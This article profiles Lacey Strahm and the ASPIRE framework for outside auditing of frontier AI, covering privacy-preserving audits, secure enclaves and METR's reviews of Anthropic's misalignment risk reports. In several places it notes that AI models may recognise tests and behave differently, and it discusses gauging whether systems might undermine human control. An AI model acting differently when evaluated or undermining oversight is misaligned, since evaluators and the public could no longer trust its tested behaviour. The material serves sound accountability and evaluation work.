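# Lacey Strahm and the ASPIRE framework for external scrutiny of frontier AI models

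## Lacey Strahm's career and her case for outside access to AI systems

Lacey Strahm works on technology policy at OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for answering questions about data and AI systems without their owners handing them over. In submissions to the US government, she has argued that outsiders can check how an AI system affects people without receiving the system or the data behind it. She also co-wrote, with nine others, a 2023 paper that sets out six requirements, called ASPIRE, for outside examination of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

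Companies test their own models before release, and the public mostly has to take their word for the results. The alternative is external scrutiny, in which people the developer does not employ examine an AI system through auditing, evaluation, research or red-teaming (trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses). Some of this needs no permission, since anyone with an account can look for flaws in a public chatbot. But the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, concluded in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that full assurance will often require the developer's cooperation.

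How much access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is trying to establish. A system's inputs and outputs may be enough to show that it discriminates unlawfully, but judging what a criminal could do with a large language model requires far more access. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous capabilities, told NTIA that auditors should be able to simulate being a thief who had stolen the model's parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model.

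The model owner (the company or body that holds the system or data) has reasons to refuse outside access. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says researchers struggle to get access because companies worry about security, privacy and intellectual property, and it calls those worries legitimate. According to NTIA, an outsider with access can expose trade secrets or the controls that keep users from misusing the system, and an audit of a system that makes loan recommendations may require applicants' personal data. Researchers also run a risk, because a company can pursue them for breach of contract or copyright infringement.

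One partial remedy is structured access, which gives people controlled use of a model through an interface without giving them a copy. Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) allow computation on data while limiting what anyone learns about the data. OpenMined wants to use them to build what it calls structured transparency, in which each party learns only the agreed answer to a question.

### From open data to AI audits

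Strahm holds a bachelor's degree in information science, with a concentration in American studies, from Columbia University. She later worked as an analyst at the Plaintext Group. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), on its author page *Lacey Strahm*, describes the group as a nonpartisan technology policy initiative of Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy.

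TechCongress, a programme that places technologists in congressional offices, describes Strahm's earlier work in its profile *Lacey Strahm*. Before joining OpenMined, she worked on reviving the federal government's open data movement and on helping the government put privacy-enhancing technologies to practical use. She also helped lead a Schmidt Futures programme that aimed to bring 10,000 technologists into government, partly by supporting secondments. The profile does not mention a fellowship or congressional placement for her.

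Her early publications cover the same two subjects, government data and automated decisions. The Day One Project, a policy-ideas programme at FAS, published her playbook for opening federal government data, and the *Penn Undergraduate Law Journal* published her article on the constitutionality of algorithmic decision systems. Neither TechCongress nor FAS gives dates for her degree, jobs or these publications.

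Strahm's earliest posts for OpenMined, collected on its *Lacey Strahm* page, deal with a Microsoft partnership for the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against terrorist content online, and with Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a route to the data of very large platforms. OpenMined does not say when she joined, but her submission to NTIA shows that she was there by June 2023. OpenMined calls her its Policy Lead in its summary of that submission. Its policy page also names her and Dave Buckley, without job titles. The newest post listed under her name marks two years of work under a federal programme whose pilot began in January 2024. That places her at OpenMined in 2026, and nothing suggests that she has left, though the Policy Lead title is undated.

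### Answers, not data

On 13 April 2023, NTIA published its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, with replies due by 12 June. The agency asked the public 34 questions about how to hold companies responsible for what their AI systems do, especially which policies would help audits and certification develop.

In *Response to the NTIA on AI Accountability*, Strahm argued that auditors could assess an AI system without direct access to it or its raw data, which she thought most audit proposals assumed they needed. She reasoned that data is useful to auditors only for finding out whether a system is biased or harmful, so a verified answer to that question would largely settle the dispute over who may hold the data. In practice, the auditor prepares a statistical analysis, the organisation runs it on its own data, and the auditor receives only the result.

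OpenMined's summary of the submission lists what each side would gain. Approval should come faster because the owner has less to approve, and more auditors could take part. The company keeps its users' data and its intellectual property. The regulator can oversee the work without managing access to sensitive data, which matters for an agency with little security expertise.

This reasoning is strongest when the auditor can state the question in advance. For example, an auditor can write code to test whether a lending system turns down women more often than men with the same finances, and have the lender check it. In red-teaming, however, testers decide what to try next based on what the last attempt produced, and they may not know what they are looking for until they see it. A remote system can allow many rounds of questions, but it loses the promised speed if someone has to approve each round.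 The Alignment Research Center's demand for the access a thief would have is harder still to meet with a list of agreed questions.

Strahm acknowledged that PETs were still emerging but argued that they were mature enough for outside access to companies' internal systems and that policymakers should take them seriously when writing rules. As evidence, OpenMined cited a partnership with Twitter on political bias in its recommendation algorithm, the Christchurch Call project, and work with a United Nations laboratory for PETs. None of these was an audit of a frontier model, and OpenMined develops the kind of software it was describing as mature.

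### Remote audits and the sleeping film viewer

At the same time, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was collecting views for a national AI strategy. Its *Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) set a deadline of 7 July. Strahm made a broader argument to OSTP that access to the AI system is often not enough, because the evidence of harm is elsewhere.

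Her example in *Response to OSTP on National AI Priorities* is a film recommendation service. Its developers can see how much people watch but may be unable to tell whether the recommendations keep them awake. A sleep-tracking app might have that information, but privacy and commercial rivalry make it hard to share. The service could therefore be damaging its users' sleep without its developers or anyone else knowing.

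The proposed solution is a remote audit, in five steps. Applied to the film service, they would run roughly as follows:

1. The film service hosts its recommendation system on a secure server behind a specialised API, an interface through which other programs can send it requests.
2. The sleep-tracking company shares its records securely as data on the system's effects.
3. The auditor writes and tests the analysis on mock data, invented records with the same structure as the real ones.
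4. Once the analysis has approval, it runs on the real system and the real records.
5. The auditor receives a verified answer, for instance how sleep differs between heavy and light users of the recommendations, and never sees anyone's viewing history or sleep log.

OpenMined does not specify in its summary who gives the approval in the fourth step. This matters because if the film service does, it can reject the questions most likely to embarrass it, and an auditor who needs its consent is not very independent. The second step is also difficult in practice, because someone has to match the same person's records across two companies before the analysis can find anything.

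Strahm compared this kind of evaluation with the testing of medicines. Developers first test a drug in the laboratory, and an AI system in a simulated environment. Clinical trials then show how the drug affects patients, as an evaluation in real use would show how the AI system affects its users. Monitoring continues after a drug goes on sale to catch effects the trials missed, and she wanted the same for AI. Both kinds of testing are meant to find out whether using the product makes people's lives better or worse.

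The comparison is a good argument for looking beyond the laboratory, because no test of the film recommendation system on its own would reveal a sleep problem. But besides collecting real-world data, a clinical trial assigns patients at random to the drug or a comparison group, which lets doctors attribute a difference to the drug. Matching viewing records with sleep records cannot establish cause alone, because people who already sleep badly may watch more films at night. The service would have to vary its recommendations at random between users, as online companies routinely do when they test new features, and let the auditor compare the groups.

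Drug makers must also run trials if they want to sell in the United States. Others who wrote to NTIA in 2023 cited the Food and Drug Administration for that reason, as a model of compulsory review before a product reaches the market. OpenMined's summary of the OSTP submission relies more on the benefits to companies, which would protect their systems, learn about their products' effects and show that they act responsibly. These benefits may not persuade a film service that suspects an audit would show it harms users' sleep. Remote auditing removes a good excuse for refusing access, but a law or pressure from customers would be needed to deal with owners who still refuse.

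### What NTIA took from OpenMined

NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from organisations, and published its conclusions in March 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, with the law professor Ellen P. Goodman as principal author. Goodman (2024) quotes OpenMined's submission in a footnote, beside remarks from Google DeepMind and Mastercard, to support the general point that openness can conflict with other values. In the quoted passage, OpenMined warns that the risks to privacy, security and intellectual property are "significant and legitimate" once an auditor gets hold of the underlying data. Goodman also cites OpenMined among those who urged the government to help outsiders gain access, and again when she writes that PETs can reduce the risk to people's privacy.

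Goodman's clearest borrowing from OpenMined is an idea for reducing the cost of audits. Opponents of compulsory audits had complained of the expense, which the US Chamber of Commerce put at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Goodman responds with a short list of commenters' ideas for keeping costs down. One is to standardise structured transparency, so that auditors ask specific questions instead of obtaining all the underlying data. OpenMined's submission is the first source she cites for it. Neither Goodman nor OpenMined, in its summary, estimates how much this would save.

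OpenMined writes that its comments "directly informed" the report in several key areas, and that the report cites its advocacy of structured transparency both as a way to cut costs and as a way to "balance access with security". The claim about costs is right, but the words about balance come from a submission by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Goodman quotes immediately after citing OpenMined in the same footnote. GovAI, the institution of Markus Anderljung, who led the ASPIRE paper, was making much the same case to NTIA as OpenMined, so the misattribution does not misrepresent the idea.

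OpenMined and NTIA differ more over what the technology can do. OpenMined argues that PETs can resolve the tension between access and protection. NTIA says only that they can mitigate the risks, and mentions them after more ordinary precautions, such as collecting less data and obscuring sensitive details before storing them. It also wants someone to vet researchers before they get access to certain components, and to monitor them afterwards. On that view, the software is one safeguard among several, and the owner or the government still has to trust the auditor.

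Goodman's recommendations include federal investment in tools for access to AI systems, and research to improve them, which is close to what OpenMined wanted. But many others had also asked for better access, and in her executive summary she credits no one in particular for the recommendation. OpenMined can fairly claim to have contributed to the report's treatment of audit costs. It may also have influenced the recommendations, but the citations do not establish that.

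### Later work

In 2025 and 2026 Strahm's published work moved back towards the data that governments and other institutions hold, her subject during her Plaintext years. She wrote about *Balancing Innovation and Privacy* in the final report of Congress's AI task force, which treated PETs as a way to use data while protecting individuals. Other posts that OpenMined lists under her name cover a 2025 executive order on sharing data between federal agencies. They also cover the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme that gives researchers computing power, data and software, including a NAIRR project on why students stay in education or drop out. She also reported that OpenMined had joined the data working group of the Open Forum for AI, an initiative launched at Carnegie Mellon University in 2024. Another post promotes attribution-based control, under which the people or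 institutions that provide data decide which AI outputs their data supports.

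## The six requirements of the ASPIRE framework

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith et al., 2023) set out the ASPIRE framework in November 2023, a few months after Strahm's submissions to NTIA and OSTP. The paper was published for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Eight of the ten authors gave GovAI as an affiliation. Strahm, the ninth author, was the only one from OpenMined, and the paper does not separate her contribution from the others'.

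The ASPIRE paper treats AI governance as partly a problem of information. Users choosing a product, campaigners pressing for standards and legislators drafting rules all need to know what a model can do (its capabilities), whether it reliably behaves as its users and developers intend (its controllability), and what effects it has on the world, such as spreading disinformation or displacing workers (its impacts). Developers hold most of this information, and they may misreport it, as tobacco companies did when they concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years. They may also fail to discover some of it, because a large language model has too many possible uses and behaviours for one company to check, and because a company may prefer not to look very hard.

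External scrutiny can fail, as it did at the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Its external auditors had not uncovered and reported ongoing fraud. Anderljung and colleagues blame the auditors' dependence on Enron's management, their incentives not to criticise it, formulaic auditing standards, and an oversight committee short of expertise and resources. A failed audit can do harm, because people trust a company more once an auditor has approved its accounts.

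The six requirements are access, a searching attitude, proportionality to risk, independence, resources, and expertise. They are meant to prevent such failures. The paper supports them with historical cases and earlier research, and reports no experiment. The cases are good evidence that scrutiny can fail in these ways, but they cannot show that an audit meeting all six requirements would succeed, or which requirement matters most.

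### Access

Auditors need access to a model to evaluate it, and an appendix to the paper lists nine kinds they may need.

| Kind of access | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Send many queries automatically, change how the model picks its words, and read the probabilities behind them |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further to bring out abilities that ordinary use does not reveal |
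| Base model | Study a version without safety measures, to learn what users could do if they disabled them |
| Model families and older versions | Compare models of different sizes and dates, to predict what the next one will do |
| Model internals | Examine the calculations inside the model as it produces an answer |
| Training data | Look for material likely to give the model dangerous abilities |
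| The whole deployed system | Test the model together with the smaller models, software and tools around it |
| Third-party data | Measure the system's effects on people, using records that other companies hold |
| Model information | Read about the training method, the computing power used and the developer's own test results |

Auditors want the probabilities so they can measure how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, its loss on that word is −log *p*. The average loss over a whole text is the cross-entropy loss, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity, another standard measure. An auditor who sees only finished answers cannot calculate either measure directly.

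Stephen Casper and colleagues made a fuller case for the deeper kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). At the time, auditors of leading models could mostly only query them and read the answers. Casper and colleagues argued that access to a model's inner workings would allow stronger attacks and better explanations of its behaviour, while access to code, documents and internal test results would help auditors choose what to test. They also wanted auditors to disclose their level of access, since finding no problems is weak evidence that none exist if the auditor had little access.

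More access also makes leaks more likely. Someone could steal the model, or learn enough about its size and training to build a similar one, and nobody can recall a leaked copy. Anderljung and colleagues therefore favour structured access where possible, even for studying a base model. They want governments to require secure access for qualified auditors, perhaps after vetting, and to arrange a research interface that a third party such as NAIRR could run.

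The paper recommends public support for structured access tools and PETs, the area OpenMined works in. For data on a model's impacts, it suggests privacy-preserving agreements with social media companies, citing an OpenMined tutorial, co-authored by Strahm, on auditing someone else's model. As in Strahm's film example, another company holds the evidence. PETs suit that kind of access better than they suit fine-tuning, where the auditor has to work with the model itself.

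### Searching attitude

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, make it easy to compare models. But they go out of date as models improve, and none may exist yet for a new danger. Strahm and co-authors also warn that developers could game a fixed AI test, much as Volkswagen designed cars to meet emissions limits only while regulators were testing them.

With AI, the same problem can arise without anyone intending it, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently when it does. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from its own Claude models, lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

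Anderljung and colleagues want auditors to explore models as scientists would, instead of working through a checklist. Standards should specify what auditors are looking for and let them choose the method. Auditors should try to "break" a model by provoking bad behaviour and "stretch" it to find the upper limit of its abilities, including abilities nobody predicted. The law should give them a safe harbour that protects them from liability and retaliation when they act in good faith, because people who fear punishment for an honest mistake will keep to the checklist. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest having several teams work on the same model and paying more to those that find flaws.

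That freedom creates a difficulty for regulators. If two competent teams use different methods and disagree, a standard that names only the objective does not settle which team searched well enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. On her account, a searching attitude is unavoidable for now, but it cannot yet produce the kind of verdict people expect from an auditor.

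### Proportionality to risk

Thorough scrutiny is expensive, so the paper proposes reserving the most for the most dangerous models. Nobody knows exactly how dangerous a model is before testing it, so regulators would have to start from proxies. These include the capabilities of the model's predecessors, the novelty of its training method, its potential for misuse and its intended use. A model for medicine or law enforcement would receive more scrutiny, as would one that will affect many people. Regulators would then adjust the level of scrutiny as the model's real abilities became clear. The paper recommends a classification scheme like biosafety levels, which match a laboratory's precautions to the danger of the microbes it handles.

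Aircraft certification is a historical example, since a change to an existing design faces less scrutiny than a new design. But the Boeing 737 MAX, which the paper cites elsewhere as an example of haste, was a change to an existing design, and its new flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. Novelty is therefore a risky proxy for how much scrutiny a model needs when the developer decides what counts as new. A company could describe a much more capable model as an update, so regulators would need to rely on test results instead of the label.

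In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that rank audits by how much confidence they justify, rather than ranking models by danger as biosafety-style levels would. At AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

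A regulator could combine the two scales and require a higher assurance level for a more dangerous model. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so a regulator could not yet require as much assurance for the most dangerous models as the risk might justify. Four ASPIRE authors, including Anderljung, also worked on the Brundage paper, so it develops their thinking more than it independently tests it.

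### Independence

Anderljung and colleagues, drawing on earlier research by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and others, argue that a developer must give up some control over four decisions:

- **Selection and pay.** A company that chooses and pays its auditors can reward friendly ones.
- **Scope and methods.** A company that sets the questions can put the important ones off limits.
- **Access.** Whoever grants access can in effect veto the whole examination.
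- **Use of the results.** A company that can block publication can keep findings from the people who need them.

Enron is again the cautionary case. As a remedy, the paper recommends standards covering all four decisions, standard contracts, limits on confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest.

The point about access is awkward for OpenMined, because its tools can protect a company's data while still letting that company approve or reject each analysis. The decision about pay is a problem for the framework itself, because its "resources" requirement calls for developers to give auditors money and computing power. A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by collecting the money and choosing the auditors, but the paper does not work out an arrangement. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. They would also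 make auditors disclose financial ties and make people wait before moving between AI companies and auditing firms.

### Resources

Auditors need enough time, competitive pay and computing power, which a developer can supply partly by letting them use its models for free. The paper puts the most emphasis on time. It attributes the 737 MAX crashes partly to a rushed certification process, as Boeing tried to keep up with a competitor's delivery schedule, and notes that new drugs and aircraft can undergo several years of testing.

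For the frontier models of 2023, the ASPIRE paper recommends at least six months of external scrutiny or red-teaming before release, and longer as risks grow. This matches the six months of evaluation that OpenAI's GPT-4 received. The figure is better read as following that precedent than as an estimate of how long it takes to find the important dangers, because the paper does not explain why six months would be enough. It also does not say how much of GPT-4's evaluation outsiders did.

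Outside reviewers in 2026 have worked on different schedules. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives a one-month assessment window for all four. This is only loosely comparable with six months, because METR was studying AI agents in use inside the companies rather than testing one model before its release. Other reviews come after a model's release. METR (2026) published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report in May, when the model concerned, Claude Opus 4.6, was already out.

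Six months is also a long time at the current pace of development. Anthropic's February report covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, while its August report focused on Mythos 5 and a system it calls Model 2. With a compulsory six-month wait, a developer could have a stronger model ready by the time the public received the previous one. That would strengthen developers' objections to the rule, but the wait would also give auditors time to report before the public was exposed to a model's faults.

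Testing before release covers only part of a model's life. During development, Anderljung and colleagues want outsiders to predict a model's abilities from smaller models and training data, check that the developer is keeping its safety commitments, and judge whether its security could prevent theft. Before release, auditors would imitate malicious users and stress-test the safeguards, so that their findings could affect whether and how the developer releases the model. After release, they would look for abilities that users discover through new prompts or by connecting the model to other software, and the developer might have to tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit finding should expire automatically when its main assumptions no longer hold.

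### Expertise

No single team knows enough to examine a general-purpose model. Judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes knowledge of both pathogens and weapons control, which perhaps only a few government specialists have. Other harms depend on language or culture, so Strahm and colleagues also want people from different disciplines, institutions and demographic groups. They recommend public funding to train evaluators outside the AI companies, and government help with national security questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing firms fill gaps in their expertise by subcontracting or forming consortia.

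### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A review that METR published on 20 October 2026 illustrates all six requirements in practice. It covered the part of Anthropic's August risk report about misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe was low, partly because its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and partly because its safeguards would probably limit the harm.

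In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were unsure that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

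Their *access* was limited. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had at most one of the nine kinds of access in the ASPIRE appendix, model information, and only in the company's own words. This was still useful, because the internal version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR had received more for its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts along with other material.

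A *searching attitude* is limited when reviewers have only a document, because they can question its reasoning but cannot try to break the model. Close reading still finds errors. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and judged the survey weak evidence about whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion anyway, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it.

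The October review does poorly on *proportionality*. It considered possible catastrophe from Anthropic's most capable models, yet Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as "relatively lightweight". Their reasoning also implies that scrutiny should increase, because an argument based on limited capabilities weakens with each stronger model.

The contract also fell short on *independence*, because Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor revisions after its comments, none of which changed their conclusions. Still, a veto may influence what a reviewer writes even if the company never uses it.

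Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already objected in September that METR was too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. The objection has force under ASPIRE, which calls for rules on conflicts of interest. METR has bluntly criticised Anthropic's evidence, which is a reason to doubt that it is lenient with the company, but it has accepted the main conclusion about risk in each of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

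On *resources* and *expertise*, the review names three contributors from an organisation that specialises in this work. Their knowledge is relevant, but they represent far fewer disciplines and institutions than the framework requires. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that the company could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic could still demand the removal of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

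In November METR published two assessments for which Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

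Deeper access thus gave METR firmer grounds for its judgement but made that judgement harder for everyone else to check. This is a drawback for a framework that aims for public accountability. METR's right to disclose the redactions reduces the problem somewhat, since readers know how much they are taking on trust.

### Limits of the framework

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that even well-designed scrutiny will miss some important risks, and that people may put too much faith in it. They describe ASPIRE as a high-level guide. Because detailed decisions depend on circumstances and politics, they chose recommendations that seemed useful in many situations over more concrete ones. The framework sets no minimum for most of its six requirements, with the six-month rule as the main exception, so two people could accept all six and still disagree about whether METR's October review was good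 enough.

The ASPIRE paper's other reservation is that scrutiny makes a difference only if it changes important decisions, and for that regulators and the public may need more influence over developers. METR's May review had a modest effect of this kind, as METR expected Anthropic to revise its February report. But METR could not have stopped Anthropic from using or selling a model that METR considered dangerous. Its access rests on a voluntary commitment, and Gyges argues that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority METR has. The paper recommends that governments make access compulsory. That would remove this weakness, though a regulator would still have to be willing to act on what the auditors found.

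## How an auditor can question a model without receiving it

Around the time of Strahm's June 2023 submission to NTIA, OpenMined published *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a tutorial on how her proposal to give auditors answers instead of data would work in software. Strahm is one of its nearly forty listed authors. The tutorial begins with the ways outsiders already get access to private systems, and argues that each gives the auditor either too much access or too little.

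Handing over a copy of a model or dataset is too risky for its owner, because a confidentiality agreement is almost impossible to enforce afterwards. On-site visits keep the files with the owner but are slow. At the US government's research data centres, a researcher with special sworn status goes in without electronics, works on a secure computer and leaves without the results. An employee then reviews the researcher's code, runs it and sends the results on. A fixed interface is cheaper and needs no travel, but it supports only the queries its builders foresaw. If every auditor wants something different, the owner has to keep paying engineers to extend it.

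Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, instead prefer on-site visits for studying a model's inner workings. Such visits allow a thorough examination with less risk of theft, but they consider a general system of them unfeasible for now, mainly because governments may resist foreign inspectors. A company can still agree to something similar, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it gave a METR team access like that of its employees.

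OpenMined's alternative is an interface that auditors can extend with their own code. It runs on PySyft, OpenMined's open-source Python library, which lets outsiders submit code to run on data or models that stay with their owner.

### A toxicity test on 100 rows

The tutorial's example uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and tests whether its answers to users were toxic:

1. The owner starts a PySyft server and loads a log of 100 rows, containing prompts and GPT-2's replies. The owner also loads a mock copy.
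2. The auditor opens an account on the server and downloads the mock copy.
3. Working on the mock copy, the auditor writes a short program that scores each reply for toxicity, using a ready-made classifier of hate speech.
4. The auditor submits the program as a request tied to that one dataset.
5. The owner reads the program, runs it on the real log, looks at the scores and releases them.
6. The auditor downloads the scores without having seen a real prompt or reply.

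OpenMined chose a log because it records how people used the model, whereas an auditor who writes test prompts is guessing how people might use it.

In the fifth step, the owner sees the scores first and can decide not to release them. In the tutorial's code, the owner also deposits the result by hand, so a dishonest owner could deposit a more favorable one. The auditor also can't tell whether the log is genuine, since the owner might have deleted the worst replies before loading it.

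OpenMined acknowledges this weakness in Setup 1, the simplest of the five arrangements it proposes. Setup 1 is the cheapest and handles fixed datasets such as logs and training data, but it requires the auditor to trust the owner. None of the five requires the owner to trust the auditor. The range of questions an auditor can ask widens from Setup 1 to Setup 3, and Setups 3 to 5 add ways to verify the answers. By Setup 5, an owner would find it very difficult to fake or swap what the auditor is examining. The choice of setup depends on the budget, the type of audit and how far the two sides trust each other.

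A later demonstration used the same workflow on training data. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, hosted more than 200,000 private documents, and an evaluator searched them for three biological agents standing in for more dangerous ones. The search used TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a document and the fewer documents contain it. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* reports that the search for the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of the documents it flagged were relevant. For respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), it found 60%, but only 11% of the flagged documents were relevant. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary.

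The search established that the agents were in the data, but the team could calculate those percentages only because it already knew which documents were dangerous. An auditor searching a company's hidden data would not know that the method was missing two-fifths of the documents on RSV, and would not learn this from mock data. OpenMined concluded that evaluators should measure how well their methods work before using them remotely.

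### Secure enclaves and attestation

Setup 1 does not help an auditor who also has information to keep secret, such as test questions that the developer could otherwise train its model to answer. It also does not let two companies that distrust each other combine their data. They could give the data to an intermediary, but a suitable one is hard to find. For example, an organisation that understands medicine and banking well enough to look after a hospital's and a bank's records probably works in one of those industries, and so has a conflict of interest.

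OpenMined proposes using a secure enclave instead, a protected part of a chip that encrypts data so the machine's operator cannot read it and can prove which software it runs. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. A separate, temporary key encrypts the enclave's memory.

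Attestation is the signed proof of what software the enclave is running. As each layer of software loads, the enclave computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. It then signs a report containing the fingerprints. The report must also include a new number supplied by the person checking, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The auditor and the owner each compare the fingerprints with the ones they expect. They can work out the expected fingerprints by building most of the software themselves from its public source code. They send in their files only if everything matches.

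*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), which Strahm co-wrote, illustrates this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both check that the enclave runs a program that compares two numbers, reports whose is larger and deletes everything. Then each sends in a balance. In an audit, the model and the test questions take the place of the bank balances.

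Attestation shows that the software is what the parties agreed to, but they still have to check that it is safe. The fingerprints would still match if the approved program sent the auditor's questions to the owner. Attestation of an audit also does not show that the company's customers are using the model that passed it. For this, *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry of results, which users could check against the model serving them. Its prototype, built on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, cost 21.7 times as much as running the same tests on an ordinary GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models.

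### The pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute

In 2024 OpenMined tried an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, which Strahm again co-wrote, with Trask, Yesilyurt and others, describes the pilot. It used public substitutes for all the secret material, with GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows of a public set of biology questions in place of AISI's confidential tests.

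Each organisation set up its own PySyft server with its real and mock files. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an Nvidia H100, the first GPU to support this kind of protection. A researcher wrote the test on the mock files, and both organisations reviewed and signed the code. The model and questions then travelled to the enclave over an encrypted channel, and the result went only to the researcher who had started the run. Afterwards the enclave shut down and erased what was left.

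Writing and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the other 96% or so was spent on reaching agreement. Participants also found the security details hard to interpret, and asked for something as simple as the padlock that browsers show for a secure website. An OpenMined designer had met the same difficulty in earlier interviews and workshops, and in *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* attributes most of the friction to organisation and interpretation rather than computing.

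Kendrea Beers and Helen Toner write in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the pilot evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and dataset were in the enclave. Taken literally, this leaves out the approval call and the transfer, so it should cover fewer steps than the figure of 1 minute and 11 seconds. It could be a very loose upper limit, or it could include set-up work or a different run, but Beers and Toner give no breakdown that would settle it. The OpenMined figures are more useful because they come from the people who ran the pilot and specify what was timed. Neither figure includes the weeks or months that an organisation might need to authorise such a project. The people who ran the pilot list that delay as one of their measures of success, but do not report it.

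Beers and Toner conclude that the foundational research problems have been solved, though scaling up to the largest models needs significant engineering. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues are more cautious about their own work, and say researchers still need to study whether the timing of messages between many GPUs could leak information about a model. The pilot also exposed the model's architecture to the outside researcher, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would for a commercial model.

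### The owner's veto

In OpenMined's deployments up to 2025, the owner could approve or deny every question. The ASPIRE paper warns against such a veto in its independence requirement.

An enclave partly limits this veto. In the 2024 pilot, Anthropic could read the test code but not the biology questions, so it could not have rejected a question for being embarrassing. Unlike the owner in the toxicity example, it also could not inspect the result before deciding whether to release it. But it could have refused the code or declined to take part.

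Advance approval also hinders the searching attitude that ASPIRE asks of auditors. At 28 minutes a round, a hundred rounds would take about 47 hours of joint calls. Later rounds would surely go faster, and the two sides could approve a program once and let the auditor feed it new prompts. Owners can also set PySyft to approve some requests automatically, according to OpenMined's *PySyft*. This would suit an auditor who is only varying the prompts, but an auditor who wants to examine the calculations behind a strange answer needs new code, and so another approval.

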